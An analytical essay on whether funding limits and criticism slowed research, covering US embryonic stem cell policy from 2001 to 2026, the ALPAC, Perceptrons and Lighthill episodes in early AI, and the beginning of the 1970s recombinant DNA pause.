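On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal agencies would pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put their number at more than 60. A line qualified only if the embryo was left over from fertility treatment and the donors had given informed consent and received no payment. Federal money could not be used to derive or use lines from newly destroyed embryos, create embryos for research, or clone them. The policy did not limit private or state money.

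Bush (2001), in *The President's Radio Address*, objected that extracting the cells destroys the embryo and its potential for life. This objection explains the cut-off date. He said that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made", whereas funding work on future lines would encourage people to destroy more embryos. The restriction left private laboratories free to destroy embryos, and clinics would have discarded many surplus embryos anyway. But Bush's concern was what taxpayers were sanctioning, and a funding restriction meets that concern even if it saves no embryos.

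Whether Bush's policy was a restriction depends on the baseline. Since 1995 Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Thomson had relied on money from a company, Geron. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, decided that it could support work on stem cell lines that others had derived, and invited proposals. The Bush administration froze those proposals before NIH had funded any. Bush's policy therefore led to the first federal grants in the field, worth about $24 million in 2005, according to Furman and colleagues. The policy was more generous than what scientists had in 2000 but less generous than what they had been expecting, which is the baseline used in studies that find harm.

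The policy was tighter in practice than it sounded. Laboratories could eventually order only about 20 of the 60 lines. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, which made them nearly useless for treating patients. A scientist with federal grants who also wanted to use newer lines had to keep a separate laboratory for them. Fred Gage, a Salk Institute scientist who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist, "I'm limiting my effort in this field" (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*).

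### The shortfall and the recovery

To measure the effect, Furman and colleagues took 17 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a report that NIH had published two months before the announcement. They counted the papers that cited the 16 in their database each year from 1996 to 2007 and sorted them by the corresponding author's country. Their comparison field was RNA interference, a method of silencing genes, with 51 core papers. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and biologists thought them about equally important. No government restricted RNA interference, and the techniques differ so much that a laboratory can't easily switch from one to the other.

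The difference-in-differences estimate compares the ratio of American to foreign papers on embryonic stem cells with the same ratio for RNA interference. If American papers kept pace with foreign ones on RNA interference but fell to half the foreign rate on embryonic stem cells, the estimated shortfall would be 50%.

Furman and colleagues summarise the American shortfall as 35–40%. Their main results table gives an average of 41% for 2002–2007, but the shortfall narrowed from a peak of 60% in 2003 to 33% in 2004 and 21% in 2007. The 2007 figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error runs from a shortfall of nearly half to a surplus of about a fifth, so a full recovery by then is possible but unproven.

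The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison group. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with papers published next to the core papers in the same journals, and with research on adult and animal stem cells.

| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

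The paper treats the last comparison as unreliable because scientists could move between embryonic and other stem cells. If Americans had moved into other stem cell research, US output there would have risen, making the embryonic shortfall look too large. But this comparison shows the smallest shortfall of the three. Problems in embryonic research may have spread to other stem cell research, since many laboratories used both kinds of cells. Or American scientists may have been losing ground in stem cell research generally, for reasons unrelated to embryos.

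The 2001 figures are also hard to explain. Bush announced the policy in August, too late to affect most papers published that year, so it can't explain a 51% shortfall. Furman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to uncertainty around the November 2000 presidential election, but scientists must have begun many of the 2001 papers before the vote. The estimate for 1999 also shows a shortfall of more than a third, though it is very imprecise. Some of the decline may have begun before the policy.

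The average shortfall in output was about 33% at the 25 leading US research universities and 46% at other US institutions. Output recovered almost completely after 2003 at the leading universities, but only partially at the others. Papers by exclusively American teams fell most, while papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and showed no effect afterward.

Private money explains much of the difference between institutions. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from anything federally funded. Few universities could do the same. State funding can't have started the recovery, because the first state grants for research projects, in New Jersey, came only in December 2005.

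### Why other counts disagree

Two earlier counts had also found the United States falling behind. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched for papers by keyword and found that the American share declined from 2001. Aaron Levine had used citations a year earlier, in *Trends in the geographic distribution of human embryonic stem-cell research*. Neither count could isolate the policy's effect, and Levine suggested other causes. He told The Daily Princetonian (*U.S. lags in stem cell work, study finds*, 2005) that the United States had done less stem cell research from the beginning, and his paper suggested that scientists may have gone into adult stem cells instead. Levine (2008) later compared citations to Thomson's 1998 paper with citations to the founding paper on RNA interference. He found that the United States still produced the most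 embryonic stem cell research, but that its share was smaller than in similar fields.

Other researchers found no lag. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) reported that the American contribution had stayed high throughout the decade. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) traced the disagreement partly to how the field is defined. The United States seems to decline if the field includes every paper that cites Thomson, but to hold its place if it includes only papers whose authors derived or used the cells.

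The two definitions produce fields of very different sizes. Furman and colleagues counted 442 American papers citing their core papers up to 2001. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery. Most of the 442 papers must therefore have been on related topics. The core papers date on average from 1995, three years before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. Furman and colleagues' data do show a shortfall, but it is in a broad area of biology around the restricted work.

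Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. US scientists contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference and more than their 29% in other stem cell research. But a total over twelve years can't show whether American scientists lost two or three years at the start, because even a deep early shortfall would be small beside it. Even if Americans had written all 42 of the early papers and would have written twice as many without the policy, the loss would be 42 papers, compared with the more than 600 they wrote by 2010.

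Moon and Cho test the restriction more directly by separating papers on deriving new cell lines, which federal money could not support, from papers on turning the cells into tissues, which it could. Between 1998–2001 and 2002–2005, the American share of derivation papers fell from 25% to 14%, while its share of tissue papers rose from 25% to 32%. In the later period, seven countries with permissive rules had a share of derivation papers 17.8 percentage points above their share of the whole field. We would expect this pattern if the restriction moved derivation work abroad, but the American derivation percentages could reflect as few as two of eight papers before the policy and five of 36 after it.

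Some scientists moved abroad. Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001 and cited the political uncertainty, though he had decided to go before Bush's announcement. More often, Americans stayed and found partners abroad. Vakili and colleagues report that almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and that Americans worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in RNA interference and other stem cell research. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had made the field a strategic opportunity for their countries.

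Nobody has established how much of the missing American work other countries replaced. Furman and colleagues estimate that embryonic stem cell research outside the United States grew 7% relative to RNA interference research in 2002–2003, but the margin of error runs from a loss of more than 40% to a doubling. Other countries could therefore have replaced none of the missing work or all of it.

Stricter national rules seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding limits. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as restrictive, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, because laws or strong social norms constrained the work there. These countries produced 28% of the world's other stem cell papers but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The comparison doesn't include data from before the restrictions, and the public opinion behind the laws may have deterred scientists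 by itself. Still, a scientist can't get around a national ban by finding a donor, as Harvard's scientists could with the funding limits.

### States that paid instead

In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years, in response to the federal limits. In *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, Tham and Staudt used the synthetic control method to estimate how many stem cell papers the state would have produced without the programme. California produced about 20% more than that estimate, and the quality of the average paper hardly changed.

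The estimate covers all stem cell research, so it doesn't show how much embryonic work continued because of California's funding. Some of the gain may also have come from other states, if scientists moved to California for the money. Papers that a scientist would otherwise have written in Ohio count towards California's 20% but add nothing to the national total.

Vakili and colleagues found signs that the work moved to states that funded it themselves. Publication counts in states with and without their own funding ran roughly parallel until about 2007. After that, output rose quickly in the five states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006, and fell in the states that never did. California and Massachusetts came to dominate American work on embryonic stem cells. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* describes a study of four state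 programmes. The study concluded that the programmes in California and Connecticut had raised those states' share of publications.

States provided $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007, while NIH spent $88 million on it in the 2008 financial year. Objections to embryo research had helped to create California's agency, a large new funder of stem cell research. The agency outlasted the federal limits that had prompted it, which President Obama lifted in March 2009. Voters authorised another $5.5 billion for it in 2020, as Zimmer reported in *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency*. Jensen (2026) reported in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* that it was still choosing which clinical trials to fund in September 2026.

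### Cells made without embryos

Furman and colleagues concede that citation counts miss moves into entirely new fields, and the largest such move began during the years they studied. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and turned them into cells much like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each reported doing the same with human cells. Biologists call these induced pluripotent stem cells, where "pluripotent" means able to become almost any tissue. The method serves the same goal and needs no embryo, so it is a clear case of substitution, though it is less clear that the controversy produced it.

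Yamanaka has said it influenced him. He told the New York Times in 2007 that years earlier he had looked at an embryo through a microscope in a friend's fertility clinic, thought of his daughters, and decided there must be another way. There is also evidence from before that interview, which matters because people often tidy up their motives after a success. The 2006 paper begins with two problems that embryonic stem cells pose for medicine: the ethical difficulty of using human embryos, and the risk that patients' immune systems will reject tissue grown from somebody else's cells.

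Cells made from a patient's own skin could solve both problems, and the second would have been a good reason to make them even if nobody had objected to destroying embryos. Yamanaka has also recalled that he was starting a small laboratory and wanted a project that large ones were not pursuing. Those laboratories were competing to turn embryonic stem cells into tissues.

The funding offers little evidence that American policy led to the reprogramming of skin cells into stem cells. Yamanaka worked in Japan with Japanese public money. In his 2001 address, Bush said the government would spend $250 million that year on stem cells from adults, animals, placentas and umbilical cords, but his list did not include reprogramming skin cells. He ordered federal health officials to support new ways of obtaining pluripotent cells without harming embryos in June 2007, after Yamanaka had succeeded with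 mouse cells and five months before the human results.

The new method also drew heavily on embryonic stem cell research. Yamanaka's group started with 24 candidate genes, most of them chosen for their role in embryonic stem cells, and tested success by comparing the new cells with embryonic ones. That first result relied on mouse embryos, which the American policy didn't affect. The human version depended more directly on research with human embryonic stem cells. Thomson's group chose its candidates from genes that those cells use, and first tried them on cells grown from an embryonic line. Thomson argued at the time that the discovery had come despite the restrictions. He had opposed them, so he was not neutral, but the experiments support his view that the new method depended on embryonic research. If every country had banned work on human embryonic stem cells in 1998, the human substitute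 would probably have taken longer to arrive.

There were also scientific reasons to expect a breakthrough. John Gurdon's frog experiments, published in 1962, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that an egg can reset the nucleus of a specialised cell. In 2001 another group in Kyoto reset adult mouse cells by fusing them with embryonic stem cells. The obvious next step was to find the genes responsible, and two groups published human results in the same month. The ethical objection seems to have helped turn a talented scientist towards the problem, and it made the solution more valuable. It may have brought the discovery forward by some years, but nobody has good evidence of how many.

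The years after Obama lifted the funding limits in 2009 help to separate the effect of those limits from the appeal of induced cells. Embryonic work grew, as it should have if the limits had been holding scientists back. NIH has since approved 503 lines, and its grantees still use them. But NIH (2026) reports that its support for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly level since 2019, while support for induced cells keeps rising. Induced cells are easier to obtain, and scientists can make them from a patient with the disease they want to study. Those advantages would attract researchers whatever they thought about embryos.

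### New limits in 2026

On 22 January 2026, NIH stopped supporting any research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories and elsewhere. In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya said that researchers were using less of the tissue, that good alternatives existed, and that public money should go where it does the most for innovation. HealthDay's *NIH ends funding for research using human fetal tissue* reports that annual spending on this research had fallen from $115 million in 2018. In the same article, a representative of the International Society for Stem Cell Research calls fetal tissue the "gold standard" for showing how human organs form. Scientists may still use cell lines made from fetal cells years ago, according to Associated Press (2026).

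The decline may be an effect of an earlier restriction, which makes it weaker evidence that scientists no longer need fetal tissue. NIH dates the decline from 2019, when the first Trump administration ended fetal tissue research in government laboratories and sent outside proposals to an ethics board. The Biden administration lifted those limits in 2021, but some laboratories had probably switched methods by then.

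A day after the fetal tissue decision, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public where other methods could replace embryonic cells. Scientists with NIH grants may still use the 503 approved lines. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) reports that a federation of American biology societies asked NIH to lift the pause. The International Society for Stem Cell Research did the same and warned of disruption to clinical research on neurological and metabolic diseases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The comment period closed on 24 April 2026, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since.

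So far the pause has probably stopped little work. For years laboratories had been submitting fewer cell lines to NIH, which had not approved a new one since December 2023. Induced cells have also changed the political debate over further limits. In 2001, officials who wanted to restrict embryonic research had to admit that nothing could replace embryonic cells. Officials who favor limits can now point to induced cells as a substitute that scientists already use, though many of those scientists say they still need embryonic cells to check the induced ones against.

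## Whether hostile reviews or stalled methods cut early AI research

The American stem cell limits came from a moral objection to promising research. In the best-known attacks on early AI research, between 1966 and 1973, critics condemned machine translation, neural networks and robot-building mainly because they thought the work unpromising or useless, not morally wrong. Each method was already in trouble when critics attacked it. That could explain much of the decline, though people usually cite these attacks as proof that criticism once changed the course of AI.

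### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s, US military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Russian documents quickly, so they paid universities and companies to write translation programs. One of the first, at Georgetown University, replaced Russian words with English ones and rearranged some of them. By 1964 the agencies were hearing conflicting opinions about whether such programs would work. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

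The committee judged machine translation only by its practical value, because the agencies had funded it for practical use. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, summarises its case. The government had no shortage of translators, since one agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Machines weren't faster either. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards, while outside contractors took at least 65 days and the fastest human service took 15 days for 50 pages. Uncorrected output was cheap to produce but took about twice as long to read. That extra time cost the agency money for every reader, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

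Some people with a commercial interest in the technology agreed. According to the National Academy of Sciences, J.C.R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, which was developing a translation system, told the committee they would not advise their employers to offer a machine translation service.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* puts government spending on machine translation over ten years at $20 million, more than the government spent on ordinary translation in a year. Hutchins thinks the true figure for American research was nearer $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force's money seems to have gone to computer equipment.

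The National Academy of Sciences' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* shows that the largest sponsor, the Air Force, had begun to pull back long before the committee's report. Its spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to just over $2 million in 1964, and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. The National Science Foundation's listed grants, added up by date, rose from about $0.4 million in 1960 to $1.5 million in 1964. All the 1964 grants date from the first half of that year, but the list has only $538,000 for the first half of 1965. Some grants ran for several years, so one low half-year is weak evidence, but the Foundation may have been waiting for the committee's verdict.

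After the report, support shrank slowly. In *A Survey of Machine Translation* (1985), Slocum counted three government-funded projects left in the United States by 1973 and none by late 1975. Hutchins points out that several other projects had closed before the report. Those at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, received no funding after 1963.

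The rival explanation is that the available methods had reached their limits. Rudolph Troike, who directed the Center for Applied Linguistics, did not accept the committee's verdict. He noted in *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) that scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and at Euratom, the European nuclear research body, had chosen machine translations over human ones when offered both. Yet even he called the cut "timely", because existing programs had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day could offer. As an advocate of the field, he had little reason to concede this unless he believed it.

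But stalled methods don't explain everything the funders did. Pierce's committee had also asked for more money for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) opens with a letter recording a fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for that field as well. The letter proposes $2.5–3 million a year for it. Slocum writes that funders adopted the committee's recommendations except this one. If they had been following expert advice, they would have paid for the linguistics too. They seem instead to have wanted to withdraw, and to have used the part of the report that justified it. News coverage may have made this easier. Nelson (1967) told readers of *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research, which was a fair account of its main message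 but not of everything it wanted.

The ALPAC report's effect is clearest in the difference between countries. Slocum says that by 1985 the Japanese and European governments were subsidising machine translation heavily, while the American government funded none. Researchers everywhere had access to much the same linguistics and computers, so technical failure can't explain the difference. Part of it must come from need, since the European Community had to publish in many languages and American scientists could mostly read English. Hutchins blames ALPAC for much of the rest and says that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

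People kept using the systems the committee had dismissed. Euratom used the Georgetown program until 1976. Peter Toma, who had worked on it, started a company and built Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970. ALPAC probably hastened and prolonged an American retreat from machine translation that had already begun, and the work that survived moved to companies and other countries.

### Perceptrons and the exclusive-or problem

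In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simplified neurons. The US Navy paid for it and announced it at a press conference. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) preferred symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do.

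The simplest example uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A single-layer perceptron multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. Otherwise it outputs 0. The exclusive-or function is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so the weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ.
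- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights can work.

An extra unit between input and output solves the problem. This unit, h, is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and it has a weight of −2. The machine outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2h is greater than 0.5, so it computes exclusive-or. But at the time, nobody had a reliable rule by which a machine could learn the weights of such hidden units.

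Specialists had known about the limits of single-layer machines for years. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on Mikel Olazaran's interviews with many of the participants, cites a 1961 review by J.K. Hawkins that uses exclusive-or to illustrate them. Minsky and Papert proved much more, including results on whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is all in one piece. But on machines with several layers, which the enthusiasts cared about, they offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".

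Two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow said his team at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers at once. Around 1965 they found that their learning rule for a single neuron worked very well in antennas that tune out interference, and they stopped working on neural networks. Other engineers later used the same rule, under the name adaptive filtering, in modems and telephone echo cancellers. At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group faced the same training problem while its funding was running out. In about 1966 the group turned to a symbolic AI project, a mobile robot called Shakey, and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language they needed.

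Rosenblatt continued his research until he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he could not get the large grants he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who handled such grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out, because he wasn't promising major practical results. Denicoff's former colleague Marshall Yovits thought a larger machine would have been pointless. Both men were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and neither would have wanted to say that a rival's campaign had swayed his office.

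So the book can't have caused the collapse of the mid-1960s, but Minsky and Papert might have contributed to it. Minsky had been debating Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and he and Papert began their study around 1963. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing "funding and research energy" wasted on neural networks. By the mid-1960s many of their arguments were circulating, and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had far more money than the Navy office, had sided with symbolic AI.

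Olazaran concludes that nothing in the mathematics forced researchers to abandon neural networks as a whole, and that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies. He starts from a school of sociology that holds that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific controversy ends, because the controversy decides which side is technically superior. His interviews support a technical explanation more than his theory does. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group both said they left because they were stuck, and Widrow considered the book irrelevant to the machines he had been building.

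*Perceptrons* probably did more to keep people out of neural network research in the 1970s than to drive them out in the 1960s. Minsky boasted in 1981 that the book had stopped a literature of several thousand papers. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT at the time, remembered "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. Papert later took a more ironic view of his role, and complained in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale. The discouragement was strongest in the United States. Researchers in Europe and Japan kept going, often describing their work as brain science or psychology, which protected them from the argument about AI.

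### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI projects, and university groups were pressing for an expensive American computer. The Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. He spent about two months on his survey, which the Council published in 1973 with replies from other scientists, in the volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

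Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A, for advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out chemical structures. Category C, for computer-based studies of the central nervous system, covered models of how brains work. He thought both had produced respectable results, though fewer than researchers had promised. Category B, for "bridge" and "building robots", covered machines that imitated human abilities in toy settings, such as stacking blocks on a table. Its defenders argued that it could teach researchers in the other two categories something useful. Lighthill found its results so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

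Lighthill blamed many of the failures on what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, and its computer can check a million sequences of actions a second. It can check every six-step plan in one second. Checking every twelve-step plan would take more than eleven days, and every eighteen-step plan about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject, which let the machine ignore most of the possibilities. Such programs did not look like steps towards general intelligence.

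He also judged that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". For machine translation he relied on the ALPAC report, so the two reviews are not entirely independent evidence against AI.

The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) and found that the Council had given him a steer before he began. Agar also traces the attack on category B to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. He was therefore likely to be hard on a category whose value lay in helping other categories. If the Council already had doubts and chose a reviewer who would share them, the report was partly a way to carry out a decision rather than the cause of it. However, a steer is weaker than an instruction, and plenty of Lighthill's evidence came from AI researchers who had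 written to him about their own disappointment.

Conditions at Edinburgh, Britain's largest AI centre, made the work easy to cut. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that its concentration of talent, its publicity and its light teaching duties "attracted hostility from other departments". The AI researchers also quarrelled among themselves. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes friction over administrative chores and access to computers after the psychologist Richard Gregory left in 1970, a year before the Council approached Lighthill. Donald Michie, the department's director, attacked the report in print, but his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill, so a funder deciding whether to defend Edinburgh would have found its leading scientists divided. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974.

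Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, though he gives no yearly figures. The overview that introduces Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, but notes that research continued. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, suggested in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) how one man's opinion could have had such an effect. He had sat on a research board and a jury in the same period, and in both, sensible people with no firm view were grateful when anyone offered one and adopted it. Lam thought that most of those who acted on Lighthill's report had never read it and believed it was more hostile than it was. His explanation is plausible, but he offers it as an analogy, not as evidence of what happened inside the Council.

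Lam also considers the objection that Lighthill's pessimism was self-fulfilling, because the projects he discouraged never had the chance to prove him wrong. Lam thinks Lighthill was right more often than wrong. Ordinary speech recognition still wasn't on the market in 1990, but machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected.

Japan prompted the recovery in October 1981 by announcing a ten-year computing programme with AI at its centre. Olazaran puts the programme's cost at $850 million. Within a year British officials were planning a response, and AI became part of the national Alvey Programme. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, helped make the case for it, although he had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and a colleague recommended a significant upgrade of staff and equipment at Edinburgh.

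Lighthill still defended his report in a letter that November, and credited it with helping AI at Edinburgh to flourish, since Michie had "moved to the sidelines". The Council's successor supported AI again anyway. Nobody had solved the combinatorial explosion by then, and the programs that companies were starting to buy avoided it in the way Lighthill had described, by storing expert knowledge about a narrow subject. Fear of Japan seems to have done more than any scientific rebuttal to end the British cuts, which suggests that a critic can have little influence on a funder once a rival country starts spending.

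### American cuts and Weizenbaum's ethical critique

American AI researchers lost money in the same years without a review like the Lighthill report. Olazaran, drawing on the writer David Dickson, dates the general slowdown in US science funding to about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget then limited the Defense Department to supporting research directly relevant to a military need. At a memorial for Rosenblatt, the head of his division at Cornell said that Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and had been "a victim of the Mansfield amendment". ARPA began to insist on practical missions, which hurt the Shakey project, among others.

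The amendment applied to physics and psychology as much as to AI, so it can explain the loss of speculative projects even if critics of AI had no influence. Histories of the period usually add that the agency, by then called DARPA, was disappointed with its work on speech recognition. If so, poor results led to another cut. The amendment and the disappointment would also have reinforced each other, because an official who must show military relevance has less patience with a method that isn't working.

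Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was one prominent critic of the 1970s who did make an ethical case. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can, such as work that calls for human understanding and care. Better programs would make this objection more pressing.

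Weizenbaum's book came too late to explain the cuts, since ALPAC, the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report all preceded it. Its effect on later funding is harder to judge. According to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, support for computer science from the four main federal sources rose from just over $50 million in 1976 to more than $500 million, so there was clearly no general retreat from computing. But AI was only one part of that total, and the loss of a few grants for automated therapy or speech recognition would not show up in it. Finding an effect would require comparing grants for the uses Weizenbaum objected to with grants for similar work he did not object to.

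Weizenbaum was also in a weaker position than the other critics. Pierce and Lighthill reported to agencies that had asked for advice and were about to make a decision. Minsky led a group that competed with Rosenblatt for the same money. Weizenbaum wrote for his colleagues and the public, and no funder had promised to respond.

### The return of neural networks

The revival of neural networks in the 1980s allows a version of the return test, which is whether researchers resume work once the technical obstacle is gone. The obstacle had been training hidden units, and back-propagation, which became widely known in 1986, removed it. The method measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to estimate how much each weight contributed, and then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It needs units that respond smoothly. With the abrupt thresholds of the 1960s,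 a small change to a weight usually had no effect on the output, and so did not show which way to adjust it.

Researchers then returned quickly. Olazaran cites a 1990 survey in which most people working on neural networks had entered the field in the late 1980s. They did so even though leading sceptics had not changed their minds. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "little clear-cut change in the conceptual basis of the field", and other critics said that nothing important had happened in thirty years. This is what one would expect if the lack of a training method had kept most people away.

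The effects of criticism and stalled methods are harder to separate here than they would be for an ethical objection, because the criticism was largely about the technical obstacle itself. The best-known argument against neural networks lost its force once networks with several layers could learn. By then, processors were also much cheaper, computer designers had become interested in machines that do many things at once, and symbolic AI was struggling with speech and vision. Machine translation recovered under similarly mixed conditions. Hutchins (1994) dates its revival to about ten years after ALPAC. *Machine Translation* (Hutchins) attributes the progress of the 1980s to new approaches, but growing international trade had also given companies a reason to pay for machine translation.

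The quick return of neural network research doesn't rule out a long delay before it. Paul Werbos described back-propagation in a Harvard thesis in 1974, and hardly anyone took it up for a decade. If Minsky and Papert persuaded people that the problem wasn't worth working on, they may have caused that delay.

Whether critics delayed neural networks depends on whether anyone could have used back-propagation earlier. Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that technical limits killed neural networks in the 1960s and back-propagation revived them. A computer engineer who commented on the essay argued that network hardware would have been unaffordable at the time. Another commenter replied that some celebrated programs of the 1990s were small enough for 1960s machines, and estimated that training one that learned backgammon took about 2 × 10¹³ calculations. At a million calculations a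 second, which only very large computers of the late 1960s could manage, the training would have taken nearly eight months. A rich laboratory might have done it once, but hardly often enough to learn from its failures. By the late 1970s the cost would have been much lower, so the critics could plausibly have delayed neural networks by some years, though probably not by the full two decades between Widrow's departure and the revival.

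## What the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s changed

Biologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, just as the method had begun to work. Critics of early AI mostly attacked methods that had stalled, but stalling can't explain what happened after the biologists' pause. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. One enzyme cuts both pieces at a particular sequence, and another seals them together. Scientists often join the piece they want to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacterium copies the added gene whenever it divides, which biologists call cloning the gene. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the corresponding protein, so a tank of bacteria might produce human insulin.

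### From a cancelled experiment to a worldwide pause

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, which worked on SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells cancerous in a dish. Mertz planned to clone SV40 genes in *E. coli* to study what they do. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor Robert Pollack urged Berg to stop it, because bacteria carrying cancer genes might spread from person to person. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz already had doubts about genetic engineering and gave up the plan. Berg suspended this line of work that winter.

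Mertz still helped to make joining DNA much simpler. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves matching "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts. By June she had used it to attach SV40 to a bacterial plasmid, but she sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the same enzyme to clone bacterial genes. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to clone frog DNA, which he thought would cause less alarm than a tumour virus. If Mertz's molecule would have multiplied in bacteria, her restraint delayed the first cloned gene by about nine months and let others take the credit.

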